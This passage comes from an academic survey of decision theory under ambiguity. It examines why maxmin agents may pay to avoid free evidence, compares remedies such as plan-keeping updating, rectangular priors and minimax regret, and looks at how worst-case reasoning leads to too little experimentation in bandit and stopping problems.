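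If she stays ambiguous after accepting, the information will have negative value for her in some choice. Suppose she keeps her original ranges for yellow and for black given "not yellow", and combines them freely. Her probability for black then runs from 1/9 to 1. In the choice between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, she again secures 10/3 by accepting and 20/3 by refusing. Hill could say that she has lost some information, because economists usually treat a wider set of priors as knowing less. But the only information the wider set seems to leave out is that a third of the balls are black, and she still has that information. Agreeing to hear about a ball doesn't change the urn, unlike insuring property, which may make people look after it less carefully.

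The bet with two urns gives the same result, since she would have to settle on an exact split of the marbles before hearing which urn the coin picked. Hill's defence therefore covers real cases of displaced information but not the standard examples of refusal. Other restrictions on her beliefs may be less demanding. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes one under which worst-case agents value more informative experiments at least as highly as less informative ones.

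### Trusting a better-informed self

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that agents with sets of priors may pay to avoid evidence, but argues that they still value it in the sense that they treat whoever has it as an expert. An agent with a single prior who will update on the evidence does this automatically. If she learned only that her informed self would put the probability of rain at 0.7, she would put it at 0.7 too.

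Matching the expert's whole range of probabilities is the obvious extension to sets of priors, but it fails when dilation occurs. In the two-urn problem, the agent knows that her informed self will assign black a probability range from 0 to 1. If she treats that self as the expert, she has to adopt the same range now, even though she knows that the chance of black is 0.5.

Molinari therefore proposes a principle called Strong Total Trust. A gamble is desirable to an agent if its expected payoff is positive under every prior in her set. She trusts an expert in this sense if, supposing that the expert finds a gamble desirable, she finds it desirable too. Molinari proves that an agent whose priors all give some probability to every possibility trusts her informed self in this way. This is because, under each prior, a gamble's expected payoff given that one of several results occurred is an average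 of its expected payoffs given each result, and an average of positive numbers is positive.

One can also describe this trust with a box that chooses between two options for the agent. It starts with one option and swaps it for the other only if every prior of her informed self favours the other. If a swap is possible, the agent strictly prefers the box to its starting option. With Siniscalchi's bets, a box that starts with red swaps to black-or-yellow if the ball is yellow, since every prior then favours that bet. If the ball is not yellow, some priors favour red and others black, so the box keeps red. It therefore wins on red or yellow and secures 20/3, twice what the agent can secure by choosing for herself after the news.

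This helps to explain how the agent can trust her informed self and still pay to stop that self from choosing. She trusts it where all her priors agree, but after "not yellow" it switches to black even though the priors disagree about which colour is better. The box would solve the problem only by binding her to a plan, which brings back Siniscalchi's point about commitment. Molinari's result also covers only choices between two options. He acknowledges that supporters of the maxmin rule may find this notion of desirability inadequate, though he thinks there are independent reasons to reject the rule.

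### Justifying and explaining a refusal

Of these replies, Hill's justifies refusal most completely, because it would satisfy even someone who rejects ambiguity aversion. Hill shows that the information was not really free, so the reply applies only where accepting it would mean giving up other information. Molinari explains why a refusal need not show contempt for evidence, but does not argue that paying to avoid evidence is reasonable.

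Siniscalchi justifies refusing the information, given what the agent will do later. If she is certain to switch to black, accepting the news secures 3.33 and refusing secures 6.67, so she would be foolish to accept. He does not justify the preferences that make her switch; he only explains why they conflict and observes that she may stand by them after reflection. That may be enough for a person who has considered the alternatives and still finds each bet right when she makes it, but it is a weak defense for someone who regrets the loss and could adopt a different rule.

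## Can an agent stay averse to ambiguity and never pay to avoid evidence?

Once an agent hears which urn the coin picked, she declines the bet under the maxmin rule. If she regrets the loss, she needs a way to keep valuing the bet at 1. She could change how she updates, restrict her set of priors, or stop choosing by the worst case. Most of these changes stop her refusing the information in the urn problem, but all have drawbacks.

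### Keeping to the plan

The most direct remedy is to make the agent willing to carry out her original plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, found update rules that do this for every maxmin agent, as long as all her priors give the evidence some probability. She conditions only some of her priors on the evidence and drops the rest. Which ones she keeps depends on her plan and on what else she could have done.

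In the urn problem, she plans to bet whichever urn it is. Suppose she hears "X". If θ is the share of black marbles in X, the bet is now worth 4θ − 1. She first finds the priors under which betting is at least as good as declining, which are those with θ of at least ¼. The lowest value any of them gives the bet is 0. She then keeps every prior that values the bet at 0 or more, which here are the same priors. Her probability for black now runs from ¼ to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so betting is no worse than declining even in the worst case. After "Y", the same steps remove the priors with θ above ¾, and her probability for black again runs from ¼ to 1. She bets on either urn, so the news is worth 0 to her.

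That is the widest set she can keep, and it leaves her indifferent between betting and declining. She could keep a narrower set, such as the single prior with θ = ½, and then strictly prefer to bet. But Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule that leaves her a maxmin agent can always preserve a strict preference. In some problems, a plan she strictly preferred at the start ends up only as good as an alternative.

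The drawback is that her later choices depend on branches that can no longer occur. Suppose the bet is on offer only if the coin picks X. Betting on X alone has a worst case of −½, so her best plan is to decline when she hears "X", and she does. If the bet would also have been on offer had the coin picked Y, she accepts it when she hears "X". The urn, her knowledge of it, and the amounts she could win or lose are the same in both cases.

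One can defend this behaviour on the grounds that she accepted the bet as a package, in which any black marbles missing from X would be in Y, and going through with it on X is part of what she agreed to. But once the coin has picked X, marbles in Y can no longer help her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein made the same complaint about sunk costs.

Her beliefs are also hard to justify as a response to the evidence. The coin toss carries no information about how the marbles are split, yet after hearing "X" she stops considering that X may have few black marbles, and likewise for Y. Her beliefs even depend on which other options were on the menu. In an example from Hanany and Klibanoff, an urn holds 120 balls. Of these, 40 are black, between 30 and 50 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent will hear whether the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, she can bet on black, bet on red, or take 19/36 of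 the prize for certain.

| If the ball is yellow, she gets | Her best plan after "not yellow" | Probability of black she must then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bet on black | At least 0.53 |
| The full prize | Bet on red | At most 0.47 |

Conditioning all her priors on "not yellow" would give black a probability between 0.44 and 0.57 in both problems. To follow her plan, she has to keep only the upper part of this range in one problem and only the lower part in the other, and the two parts do not overlap. So no single set of beliefs about the urn after "not yellow" would let her follow her plan in both problems.

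Something similar happens in the smooth ambiguity model, where the agent weights the possible distributions instead of looking only at the worst. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) consider an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. Either 20 or 40 of the 60 are red, and the agent thinks these two cases equally likely. If she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the 20-red case a weight of 0.42. Under their plan-keeping rule, for one specific degree of ambiguity aversion, the weight is 0.46 if she had bet on black and 0.38 if she had bet on red-or-yellow. They suggest that one could see this as rationalisation after the fact, in which she adjusts her beliefs to fit her choice. People may do this, but few would consider it a good way to form beliefs.

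Because the rule depends on the menu, it also takes more work to apply than prior-by-prior updating. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) developed algorithms for it in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe them as easy to implement.

### Resolute choice

An agent could also do what she planned without changing how she updates. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. After hearing "X", the resolute agent may well think that declining is better, but she bets because that was the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their updating as one way to carry out McClennen's idea without making the agent act against her current preferences, since it changes those preferences to agree with the plan.

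Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* defends a general principle for resolute agents. If an agent is certain that she will follow whichever available plan looks best before the evidence arrives, she should prefer more informative free evidence to less informative free evidence. Having no evidence is the least informative case, so she should never pay to avoid evidence.

Ye argues that better evidence gives an agent more ways to make her acts depend on the state of the world, and takes none away. Suppose one weather forecast is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. With the better forecast, she can carry an umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones, which she cannot do with the worse forecast. She can also reproduce what the worse one would give her, 80 per cent and 20 per cent, by taking the umbrella with probability 7/8 when the better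 forecast predicts rain and 1/8 when it doesn't. If she will pick the best of these options by her present standards, having more of them cannot hurt her.

Çelen used the same idea for maxmin agents who can commit themselves, but Ye's version also covers most other alternatives to expected utility. Ye's version requires a decision rule under which adding options never makes an impermissible option permissible. The maxmin rule satisfies this because an option that scores below the highest still does after others are added. Ye names regret theory as one kind of theory that doesn't satisfy it.

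The principle also helps the agents in Skyrms's and Neth's examples, who turned down information because they doubted that they would update on it properly. If such an agent is certain to follow her original plan, her later beliefs won't affect what she does.

Ye does not claim that rational people are resolute. It seems inconsistent to think the best plan is to bet if the urn is X, and then not to bet when it is. But a resolute agent must sometimes choose the option she then regards as worse, and many philosophers think this is irrational. Ye suggests that the dispute may depend on whether an agent is one person extended over time or a series of selves with separate interests. If she is one person, it is easier to see why an earlier judgement should bind her.

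She also needs some way to become certain that she will keep to the plan. Ye mentions commitment devices, or a way of making sure that she acts automatically and never reconsiders. Either would give her the commitment that the agent with the two urns lacked, so resolute choice is a separate remedy only for someone who can keep to a plan just by deciding to.

### Rectangular sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept prior-by-prior updating and the maxmin rule, but allowed only sets of priors that are rectangular, as in Hill's argument, with respect to the news the agent expects. Such a set combines every probability for the news with every distribution after it. The worst case before the news is therefore an average of the worst cases after it, so the agent has no reason to change her plan.

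The agent with the two urns does not have a rectangular set. She knows that the urns hold ten black marbles between them, so if nine are in X, one is in Y. To make her set rectangular, she has to let the contents of the urns vary independently. Her new set includes a prior on which neither urn holds any black marbles and another on which both hold only black marbles. Her probability for black now runs from 0 to 1 both before and after the coin toss, and the bet's worst case is −1. She declines the bet with or without the news, so the news is worth 0.

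This stops her from paying to avoid evidence, but only because she now gives up the bet worth 1 whether or not she hears the coin's result. Before, she gave it up only if she heard the result. This change requires her to treat it as possible that there are no black marbles, which she knows is false.

The loss is smaller when the ambiguity is milder. Suppose she knows that each urn holds at least three black marbles, in which case the news was harmless anyway. With a rectangular set she still bets, but before the news she values the bet at only 0.2, because she allows for each urn holding just three. She would therefore sell it for 0.3, although she could work out from what she knows that it is worth 1.

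A rectangular set would be reasonable for someone who did not know the total. If two strangers had filled the urns independently, fewer black marbles in X would not have to mean more in Y, so the bet would provide no hedge for the news to destroy. The objection is therefore to adopting rectangular sets as a general rule, regardless of what one knows.

Rectangularity also protects the agent only against the news she built the set for. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that Epstein and Schneider's theory guarantees consistency only for one fixed sequence of information. For example, if the set that produces Ellsberg's choices is the right one, the theory has no rule for how the agent should respond to "not yellow". To protect herself against every possible offer of information, she would need a set that is rectangular for all of them at once, which generally leaves her with a single prior.

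### Restricting where the ambiguity may lie

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* examines when it is safe to update prior by prior and then choose by the worst case. The answer depends on what the evidence could reveal. Two possible truths belong to the same group, which statisticians call an identified set, if they give every possible result of the experiment the same probability. The experiment can provide evidence about which identified set contains the truth, but no further evidence about which member of that set is true.

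The agent's set of priors C meets the condition if we can write it as

C = { Σ ρ(g) · P_g : P_g in C_g for every group g }

Here ρ(g) is a single probability for group g, and C_g is a closed, convex set of distributions over the members of that group. With infinitely many groups, an integral replaces the sum. The agent must therefore have precise probabilities for the groups. She can have any degree of uncertainty within each group, but C must contain every combination of one distribution from each group, so her views about one group can't constrain her views about another.

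The condition holds if and only if her set of priors equals the average of the sets of beliefs she might have after each result, weighted by the results' probabilities. This extends a property of a single prior, which always equals the average of the beliefs it might turn into. The proof assumes that all her priors agree on how likely each result is, that her set is closed and convex, and that the space of possible truths is compact.

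The two-urn example fails both tests. If the experiment reveals the urn, the groups are "black or white from X" and "black or white from Y". The agent gives each group a probability of exactly ½, as the condition requires, but the known total links her views about the two. Averaging a range from 0 to 1 after "X" with a range from 0 to 1 after "Y" gives a range from 0 to 1, but she started with exactly ½.

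Ellsberg's urn fails for another reason when the news is whether the ball is yellow, since the agent has no precise probability for yellow. An urn with 30 yellow balls and 60 red or black ones in unknown proportion would pass, because the only ambiguity is between red and black, and learning whether the ball is yellow doesn't help the agent tell those apart.

When the condition holds, a more informative experiment is at least as valuable as a less informative one in every decision problem. An experiment's value is the best worst-case payoff the agent can secure after each result, averaged over the results. An experiment that reveals nothing is the least informative, so free evidence never lowers this value. The guarantee covers every experiment, noisy or not, that cannot distinguish between members of the same group, and it holds whether or not the agent may randomise.

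*Partially Identified Ambiguity* illustrates the difference with a policy maker deciding whether to approve a treatment. She believes that the average effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and that the effect in her own population is within 1 of that. If this is all she believes, her set meets the condition. Now suppose she also believes that the expected effect in her own population is exactly 0. Then if the effect there is −3 when the study effect is −2, it must be 3 when the study effect is 2, so the two cases are linked like the contents of the urns.

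With this extra belief, approving the treatment whatever the study reports has a worst-case expected payoff of 0. If she works out the worst case again after each report, the average of the two worst cases is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the report identifies the right case. This average falls from 0 when the study is no better than a coin toss to −1 when it is perfect, so better evidence makes the same decision look worse to her in advance. She would still gain from the study if she could approve after a good report and reject after a bad one, so the example shows a distorted valuation but does not yet show her refusing evidence.

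The condition is a gentler remedy than rectangularity because it doesn't require anyone to discard knowledge. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* treats choosing a whole plan in advance as the benchmark, and recommends using the worst case after each result only to agents whose priors already meet the condition. The agent with the urns would be told to plan ahead, which doesn't help if she can't keep to plans. The condition also rules out ambiguity about anything the experiment could settle, so an agent who meets it is an ordinary Bayesian about everything she might learn and is cautious only about questions the evidence will never bear on directly. This suits many statistical problems, but not someone who runs an experiment because she has no idea how it will turn out.

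### A rule that permits more

Bradley and Steele leave the set of priors and the updating as they are, and change the decision rule. They present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. It is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.
2. It can be rational to have a set of priors instead of a single one.
3. Every plausible decision rule for sets of priors sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence.

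Al-Najjar and Weinstein would reject the second claim. Bradley and Steele regard rejecting it as a last resort, and look for a rule under which the conflict is less severe. They choose the non-dominated-set rule, also known as maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. All other options are permissible.

After hearing either "X" or "Y", the agent may bet or decline, because neither choice is better under every prior. She can't predict what she will do, so it is harder to look ahead. Bradley and Steele therefore let an option have several possible values under the same prior. Mrs Black, the committee member who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, would reason as follows.

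| What the agent may do after the news | Value of learning to Mrs Black |
|---|---|
| Bet on X, decline on Y | 1.5 |
| Bet on both | 1 |
| Decline on both | 0 |
| Decline on X, bet on Y | −0.5 |

One option now counts as better than another under a prior only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. Refusing the news is worth 1 to Mrs Black, and learning it is worth between −0.5 and 1.5, so neither option is better and she may choose either.

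Bradley and Steele prove that accepting free evidence is always permissible under this rule. For any prior in the set and any piece of evidence, some act is best under that prior. No other act can beat it under every prior, so the agent will be allowed to choose it. One possible value of learning under that prior is therefore the value of learning and then always choosing the best act under that prior. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning, so refusing can never be better than learning under that prior, or under any other. The same holds for a somewhat stricter rule of Isaac Levi's, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior.

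Bradley and Steele therefore replace the first claim with a weaker one, that refusing free evidence should never be the only permissible choice. The maxmin rule violates even this, since it requires the agent with the urns to refuse. They also argue that no rule can do better. An agent who chooses with a set of priors has to give up either the independence axiom or the requirement that she can rank any two options. If she gives up independence but still ranks everything, she faces offers like Wakker's, which she must refuse. Bradley and Steele prefer to give up the ranking requirement.

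This argument assumes that the agent updates prior by prior and predicts her later choices as sophisticated choice requires. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent doesn't update prior by prior, Ye's doesn't predict her later choices in that way, and neither ever has to refuse free information. The conclusion that nothing better is available therefore holds only among agents who satisfy both assumptions.

Permission to listen is worth little to those agents. The rule also permits an agent to pay a surprisingly large amount to avoid the evidence. Bradley and Steele note that in the urn problem she may pay anything below 1.5. If she pays 1.4 and then bets, her expected payoff is −0.4 under every prior, although she could have had 0 for certain by listening and declining to bet. The rule allows this because she could do even worse by listening and then betting on the wrong urn. Even if she listens, she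 may decline to bet on either urn and give up the bet worth 1, as the maxmin agent would.

To make a definite choice, she needs a further rule for picking among the permissible options. If she picks the option with the best worst case, she will again refuse the evidence, because she foresees that she will decline after either urn. The non-dominated-set rule doesn't require her to refuse, but only the rule she adds to it could prevent her from refusing.

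Such an agent may well not be averse to ambiguity, either. In Ellsberg's urn, neither red nor black is the better bet under every prior, so the rule allows her to choose either. Most people choose red, but the rule gives her no reason to prefer it.

### Minimax regret

A rule that does pick an option is minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent obtains and what the best choice would have obtained in the same world. With a set of priors C, she chooses the option f for which the following quantity is lowest:

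max over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · [best payoff available in s − payoff of f in s]

Suppose she hears "X" and only the marble's colour matters. If she bets and the marble is white, she loses 1 when she could have had 0, a regret of 1. If she declines and it is black, she gets 0 when she could have had 3, a regret of 3. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so her worst expected regret is 1 if she bets and 3 if she declines. She therefore bets, and does the same after "Y" for the same reason. Without the news she also bets, with an expected regret of 0.5 against 1.5 for declining. She keeps the bet worth 1 in every case, so the news is worth 0.

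This remedy doesn't require her to bind herself, discard any knowledge or consult closed branches, but the result depends on details of the problem that ought not to matter, such as whether she can randomise. If she can, betting with probability ¾ after the news limits her expected regret to ¾ whatever the colour, whereas betting for certain risks a regret of 1. She therefore bets with probability ¾, and her expected payoff is 0.75. Without the news she would still bet for certain and expect 1, so the news now lowers her expected payoff by 0.25.

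Adding another bet causes a bigger problem. Suppose she can't randomise, but she can also bet on white, winning 3 if the marble is white and losing 1 if it is black.

| Option | Worst expected regret without the news | Worst expected regret after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 2 | 4 |
| Bet on white | 2 | 4 |
| Decline | 3 | 3 |

She could have won 3 whatever the colour, so the wrong bet now carries a regret of 4. Without the news, she takes either bet and expects to gain 1. After the news, she declines to bet and gets 0. Like the maxmin agent, she would pay any amount below 1 not to hear which urn it is.

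The bet on white makes her decline even though she doesn't take it. Declining was impermissible when the only alternative was the bet on black, and adding the bet on white makes it permissible. Ye's argument excludes this sort of behaviour, so a regret minimiser cannot appeal to it. She could still combine her rule with plan-keeping updating, which Hanany and Klibanoff extend to minimax regret, but then the plan-keeping protects her rather than her rule.

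Minimax regret also fails to preserve the agent's aversion to ambiguity. When there are two options, her regret depends only on the states in which they pay differently. In Ellsberg's first pair, a bet on red loses to the other bet if the ball is black, which has a probability of up to 2/3, and a bet on black loses to the other if the ball is red, which has a probability of 1/3. She therefore bets on black, preferring the unknown chance to the known one. Her regrets are the same in the second pair, because both bets also pay on yellow, so she bets on black-or-yellow. Of the two usual choices, red and black-or-yellow, she makes only the second.

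### Beliefs that no longer fit together over time

Reflection principles require an agent's present beliefs to fit with the beliefs she will have later, as they do when an agent with a single prior treats her informed self as an expert. The philosopher Nilanjan Das argued in 2023 that an agent with imprecise beliefs does not want free evidence when she updates by a rule that violates even a weak reflection principle. The dilation in the urn problem is one such mismatch between present and later beliefs.

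Das proposes a norm for choosing that applies across time instead of at each moment separately, and he doesn't conclude that the agent must give up imprecise beliefs or update differently. Ye describes the result as a value-of-evidence principle restricted to agents who follow a particular decision rule. The norm's drawback resembles that of keeping to a plan, because what the agent should do after receiving the evidence no longer depends only on what she believes and wants at that point. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, also addresses violations of reflection, along with other puzzles about imprecise beliefs, and looks for the solution in constraints on the set of priors as a whole.

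The diagnosis also fits the other remedies. Rectangular sets and partially identified ambiguity make the agent's earlier beliefs agree with her later ones. Plan-keeping updating instead changes her later beliefs, but only as much as needed for her to keep her original plan.

If staying averse to ambiguity means making both of Ellsberg's choices, an agent can do so and never pay to avoid evidence, but only by following the plan she made before seeing the evidence. One would expect this from Siniscalchi's result that she must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

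| Remedy | What she does after hearing the urn | Value of the news | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-keeping updating | Bets | 0 | Her beliefs and choices depend on closed branches and on the original menu |
| Resolute choice | Bets | 0 | She may have to act against her preferences at the time |
| Rectangular set | Declines, as she does without the news | 0 | She discards her knowledge that half the marbles are black |
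| Partially identified ambiguity | Does not apply, because the known total links the urns | – | She needs precise probabilities for everything the evidence could settle |
| Non-dominated-set rule | May bet or decline | Indefinite | She may still pay for ignorance, and has no particular reason to avoid ambiguity |
| Minimax regret | Bets | 0, but −0.25 if she may randomise and −1 if she may also bet on white | Her choices depend on options she does not take, and she no longer makes Ellsberg's choices |

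## Do worst-case decision makers experiment too little?

These remedies are for an agent who would refuse free information, but most information isn't free. The only way to find out whether a new restaurant is good may be to eat there, and a drug trial takes money and years. A maxmin agent may never run such an experiment, even if she can keep to her plans and would never refuse free information.

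### A trial that costs 0.3

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option and a new one in each of 100 rounds. The safe option pays 0.5 a round. The new one pays a fixed amount between 0.2 and 0.9, and trying it once reveals the amount. She has no idea which amounts are more likely, so her set of priors contains every distribution over them.

| Plan | Total if the new option pays 0.2 | Total if it pays 0.9 | Average if all amounts are equally likely | Largest regret |
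|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Try it once, then keep the better option | 49.7 | 90 | 61.4 | 0.3 |

The maxmin agent never tries the new option, because avoiding it guarantees 50 over 100 rounds, while trying it once guarantees only 49.7. A longer horizon doesn't change her choice, because over N rounds the guarantees are N/2 and N/2 − 0.3, and the difference is always 0.3.

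An expected-utility maximiser who thinks all the possible payoffs are equally likely does try the new option. She expects 0.55 from the first round and about 0.614 from each of the other 99, since she can go back to the safe option if the new one is worse. A minimax-regret agent also tries it, because she can lose at most 0.3 by trying it once but would miss out on 40 by never trying it if it pays 0.9.

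This is a different failure from refusing free information. The maxmin agent would have no reason to refuse if someone offered to tell her the amount for free, because it settles everything that affects her payoff. But she won't give up even 0.3 to learn it, because her worst case is 50 with or without the information, which makes it worth exactly 0 to her. The agent with the two urns refused information because she couldn't rely on herself to use it well. This agent would choose never to try even if she could commit to any plan, so resolute choice and plan-keeping updating would only make her stick to that choice.

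A worst-case decision maker who never tries a new option gets no evidence about it, so she can't find out whether her caution was mistaken. An expected-utility maximiser can also get stuck if she is nearly sure the option is bad, but unless she is certain, she will try it when enough rounds remain.

The maxmin agent won't try the new option because her set includes a prior on which it is certain to pay 0.2. If every prior in her set instead gave at least a 1 per cent chance to 0.9, trying it would have an expected total of at least 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 49.7, or about 50.1, and she would try it. With 100 rounds, any chance above about 0.75 per cent is enough, and with 1,000 rounds the threshold is about a tenth of that. So a maxmin agent may be willing to experiment, but not if her set includes a prior on which experimenting is certain to be a waste.

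### Rules that ignore the data

Statisticians have known about a version of this problem since 1951, when Savage called the maxmin criterion "ultrapessimistic". He complained that in some cases no amount of relevant experimentation would stop a person who follows it from "behaving as though he were in complete ignorance". Savage didn't spell out the argument, but *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the point is easy to demonstrate with data from a medical trial, as the economist Charles Manski did in 2004.

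Suppose a planner knows the average outcome α of the standard treatment but not the average outcome β of a new one. She sees the results of a trial and then decides what share of patients will get the new treatment. Let e(β) be the average share that her rule assigns to it, over all the results the trial might produce, when the true value is β. As set out in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), the planner's expected welfare is a weighted average of the two outcomes, which we can write as

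W(β) = α − (α − β) · e(β)

If the planner ignores the trial and never uses the new treatment, e(β) is 0 and W(β) is α for every β. If a rule uses the new treatment after some result, then e(β) is above 0 and W(β) is below α whenever β is below α and that result could still occur by chance. Its worst case is therefore below α, so the maxmin planner ignores the trial.

For example, suppose the standard treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one cures somewhere between 20 and 90 per cent. A planner could switch if the new treatment cures at least 60 of 100 patients in a trial. The worst case for this rule is a drug that cures about 48 per cent, which would pass the trial by luck about 1 per cent of the time, making the average cure rate 49.98 per cent. A drug that cures 90 per cent will almost certainly pass, and switching to it will cure 40 more patients in every 100. The maxmin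 planner gives up that possible gain to avoid an average loss of 2 cures per 10,000 patients in the worst case.

The planner in this example already has the data, and reading them does her no harm. But she never acts on them, so she would have no reason to collect them if she didn't have them.

When a decision maker knows neither treatment's cure rate, the maxmin rule may not recommend anything. If both treatments might cure nobody, every rule has a worst case of 0, so all rules tie. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) gives such ties as a reason to look for minimax-regret rules instead. Indirect evidence causes a similar problem. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policy maker who has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide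 whether to adopt it in her own. They prove for a general class of such problems that a maxmin policy maker keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

Minimax regret usually does better with trial data. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), minimax regret in common settings comes close to picking the treatment with the best average result in the trial. But it can leave data unused. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the* (2026) finds that when a planner cares about a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average, minimax regret never strictly favours a rule that uses the data.

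Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, had already argued that Savage was wrong to exempt regret from his complaint. Parmigiani showed that for decisions between two acts with at least three possible states, there is always some experiment that a minimax agent will ignore, whether she applies the rule to payoffs or to regret. For example, under regret, suppose treatment A might be better than B by 10 points, worse by 10, or worse by 2, and a test can detect only the last case. Without the test, the planner tosses a coin between the treatments and has an expected regret of 5 in each of the first two cases. The test doesn't help her tell those two cases apart, so her largest regret stays at 5 and the test has no value to her.

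Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replied that this is a much milder problem. There is always some experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. In this example, it could be a test that separates the first two cases. For a maxmin agent, there are problems in which no experiment has any value. Sadler adds that a Bayesian won't pay for every relevant experiment either. For instance, an agent with a single prior who would take the bet regardless of which urn the coin picked would pay nothing to know the urn. So a rule isn't necessarily bad because it assigns no value to some relevant experiment. Savage's complaint is serious because the maxmin rule can assign no value to any of them.

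### Learning by trying

The 100-round choice is a simple bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler choosing among several machines, or arms, learns about each one only by playing it, and each time she plays a bad one she gives up what she could have won on another. In the standard version, an expected-utility maximiser can solve the problem by calculating a number for each arm, called its Gittins index, and always playing the arm with the highest. The index is roughly the sure payment per round that would make her indifferent between taking the payment and playing the arm. It is usually higher than the arm's average payoff, because she can stop playing if the arm turns out badly.

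For the new option with 100 rounds, the corresponding number is the highest safe payment s that the agent would pass up to try it once. If v is what the new option pays, s solves

E[v] + 99 · E[max(v, s)] = 100s

A maxmin agent uses the worst prior in her set to calculate the left side.

| Beliefs about the new option | Highest safe payment she would pass up |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.84 |
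| Uniform from 0.1 to 1 | 0.92 |
| Half the probability uniform from 0.2 to 0.9, the other half anywhere in that range | 0.79 |
| A tenth uniform from 0.2 to 0.9, the rest anywhere in that range | 0.66 |
| Any distribution from 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.20 |

More risk makes a trial more attractive, since a wider spread of payoffs leaves more to gain and the agent can walk away from a bad result, but more ambiguity makes it less attractive. *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) proves, in a general model with any number of arms, that a maxmin agent has less incentive to experiment with an arm the more ambiguous it seems to her, and more incentive the more ambiguous the other arms seem. In Li's dissertation, *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, increasing the risk in an unknown arm typically strengthens the incentive to experiment with it. Li suggests that ambiguity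 might explain why people are often slow to try new technologies and consumer products.

The maxmin agent can be more cautious than the most pessimistic expected-utility maximiser whose prior is in her set. Li extends the Gittins index to sets of priors and shows that the maxmin agent's index is at most the lowest index under any single prior in her set, and in some problems strictly lower. If a safe arm pays an amount between these two indices, every member of a committee like Bradley and Steele's would want to try the unknown arm, but the committee would refuse. This can happen because the members may disagree about when to give up on the arm, and the committee judges each plan by the member who likes it least.

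Agents with multiplier preferences, who distrust their own model, are cautious too. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021), such an agent tries the ambiguous arm only if her belief in it is above a threshold, which rises with her ambiguity aversion. An extra, unambiguous source of information also raises the threshold, presumably because she can learn about the arm without playing it.

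But an agent who is reluctant to learn by experimenting may still want to be told the answer. Anderson (2012) shows that ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indexes than ambiguity-neutral agents, yet will pay more to learn an arm's true average payoff. This is because playing an ambiguous arm exposes them to uncertainty they dislike, while learning its average payoff removes that uncertainty. The ambiguity-averse agent in the smooth ambiguity model had the same reason to pay more than a neutral agent to learn the number of black balls.

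Anderson tested both predictions on six two-armed bandits in a laboratory. For each bandit, subjects stated a Gittins index and how much they would pay to learn the true average. Their indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and the amounts they would pay were significantly higher. If subjects had merely undervalued information, both would have been too low.

Anderson had described this evidence more cautiously in a thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001). Anderson found that neither risk aversion nor a bias towards immediate rewards would produce the same results. But subjects' errors varied only with the number of rounds, whereas ambiguity aversion predicts that they would also vary with small changes in the mean and variance of the arms. Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion was a likely cause of the poor play, along with mental shortcuts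 for a problem that is hard to solve exactly. People may experiment too little partly because they dislike ambiguity, but these results don't show that they reason from the worst case.

### Searching for too long

So far the agent has always had a safe option. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies an agent for whom the payoff from stopping is itself ambiguous, and who may gather too much evidence. In one example, a theorist is trying to prove a theorem and must eventually declare it true or false. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. If the theorem is true, she will find a proof after a year of work on average, and if it is false she never will. Each year of searching reduces her payoff by 0.1.

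The odds that the theorem is true fall by a factor of about 2.7 for every year without a proof. An expected-utility maximiser gives up and declares it false when its probability falls to 0.1, because the chance of finding a proof then only just covers the cost of looking. This takes 2.2 years if she starts at 0.5 and 3.6 years if she starts at 0.8.

Now suppose the theorist is a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior, and her initial probability for the theorem ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. At the start she is mainly worried about searching in vain, so the worst case is 0.5 and her best plan is to stop after 2.2 years. By then her range has fallen to between 0.10 and 0.31. If she stops as planned, the probability that she declares a true theorem false could be as high as 0.31, so stopping guarantees her only 0.69. Searching until the top of her range has fallen to 0.1 guarantees her about 0.80,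 so she continues for another 1.4 years.

| Who is searching | When she gives up if she finds no proof |
|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser who starts at 0.5 | After 2.2 years |
| Expected-utility maximiser who starts at 0.8 | After 3.6 years |
| Maxmin agent who can commit to a plan | After 2.2 years |
| Naive maxmin agent | After 3.6 years |
| Sophisticated maxmin agent | Between 15 and 18 months with a chance of about 5 per cent, otherwise after 3.6 years |
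| Maxmin agent who allows any probability from 0 to 1 | At random, after 3.2 years on average |

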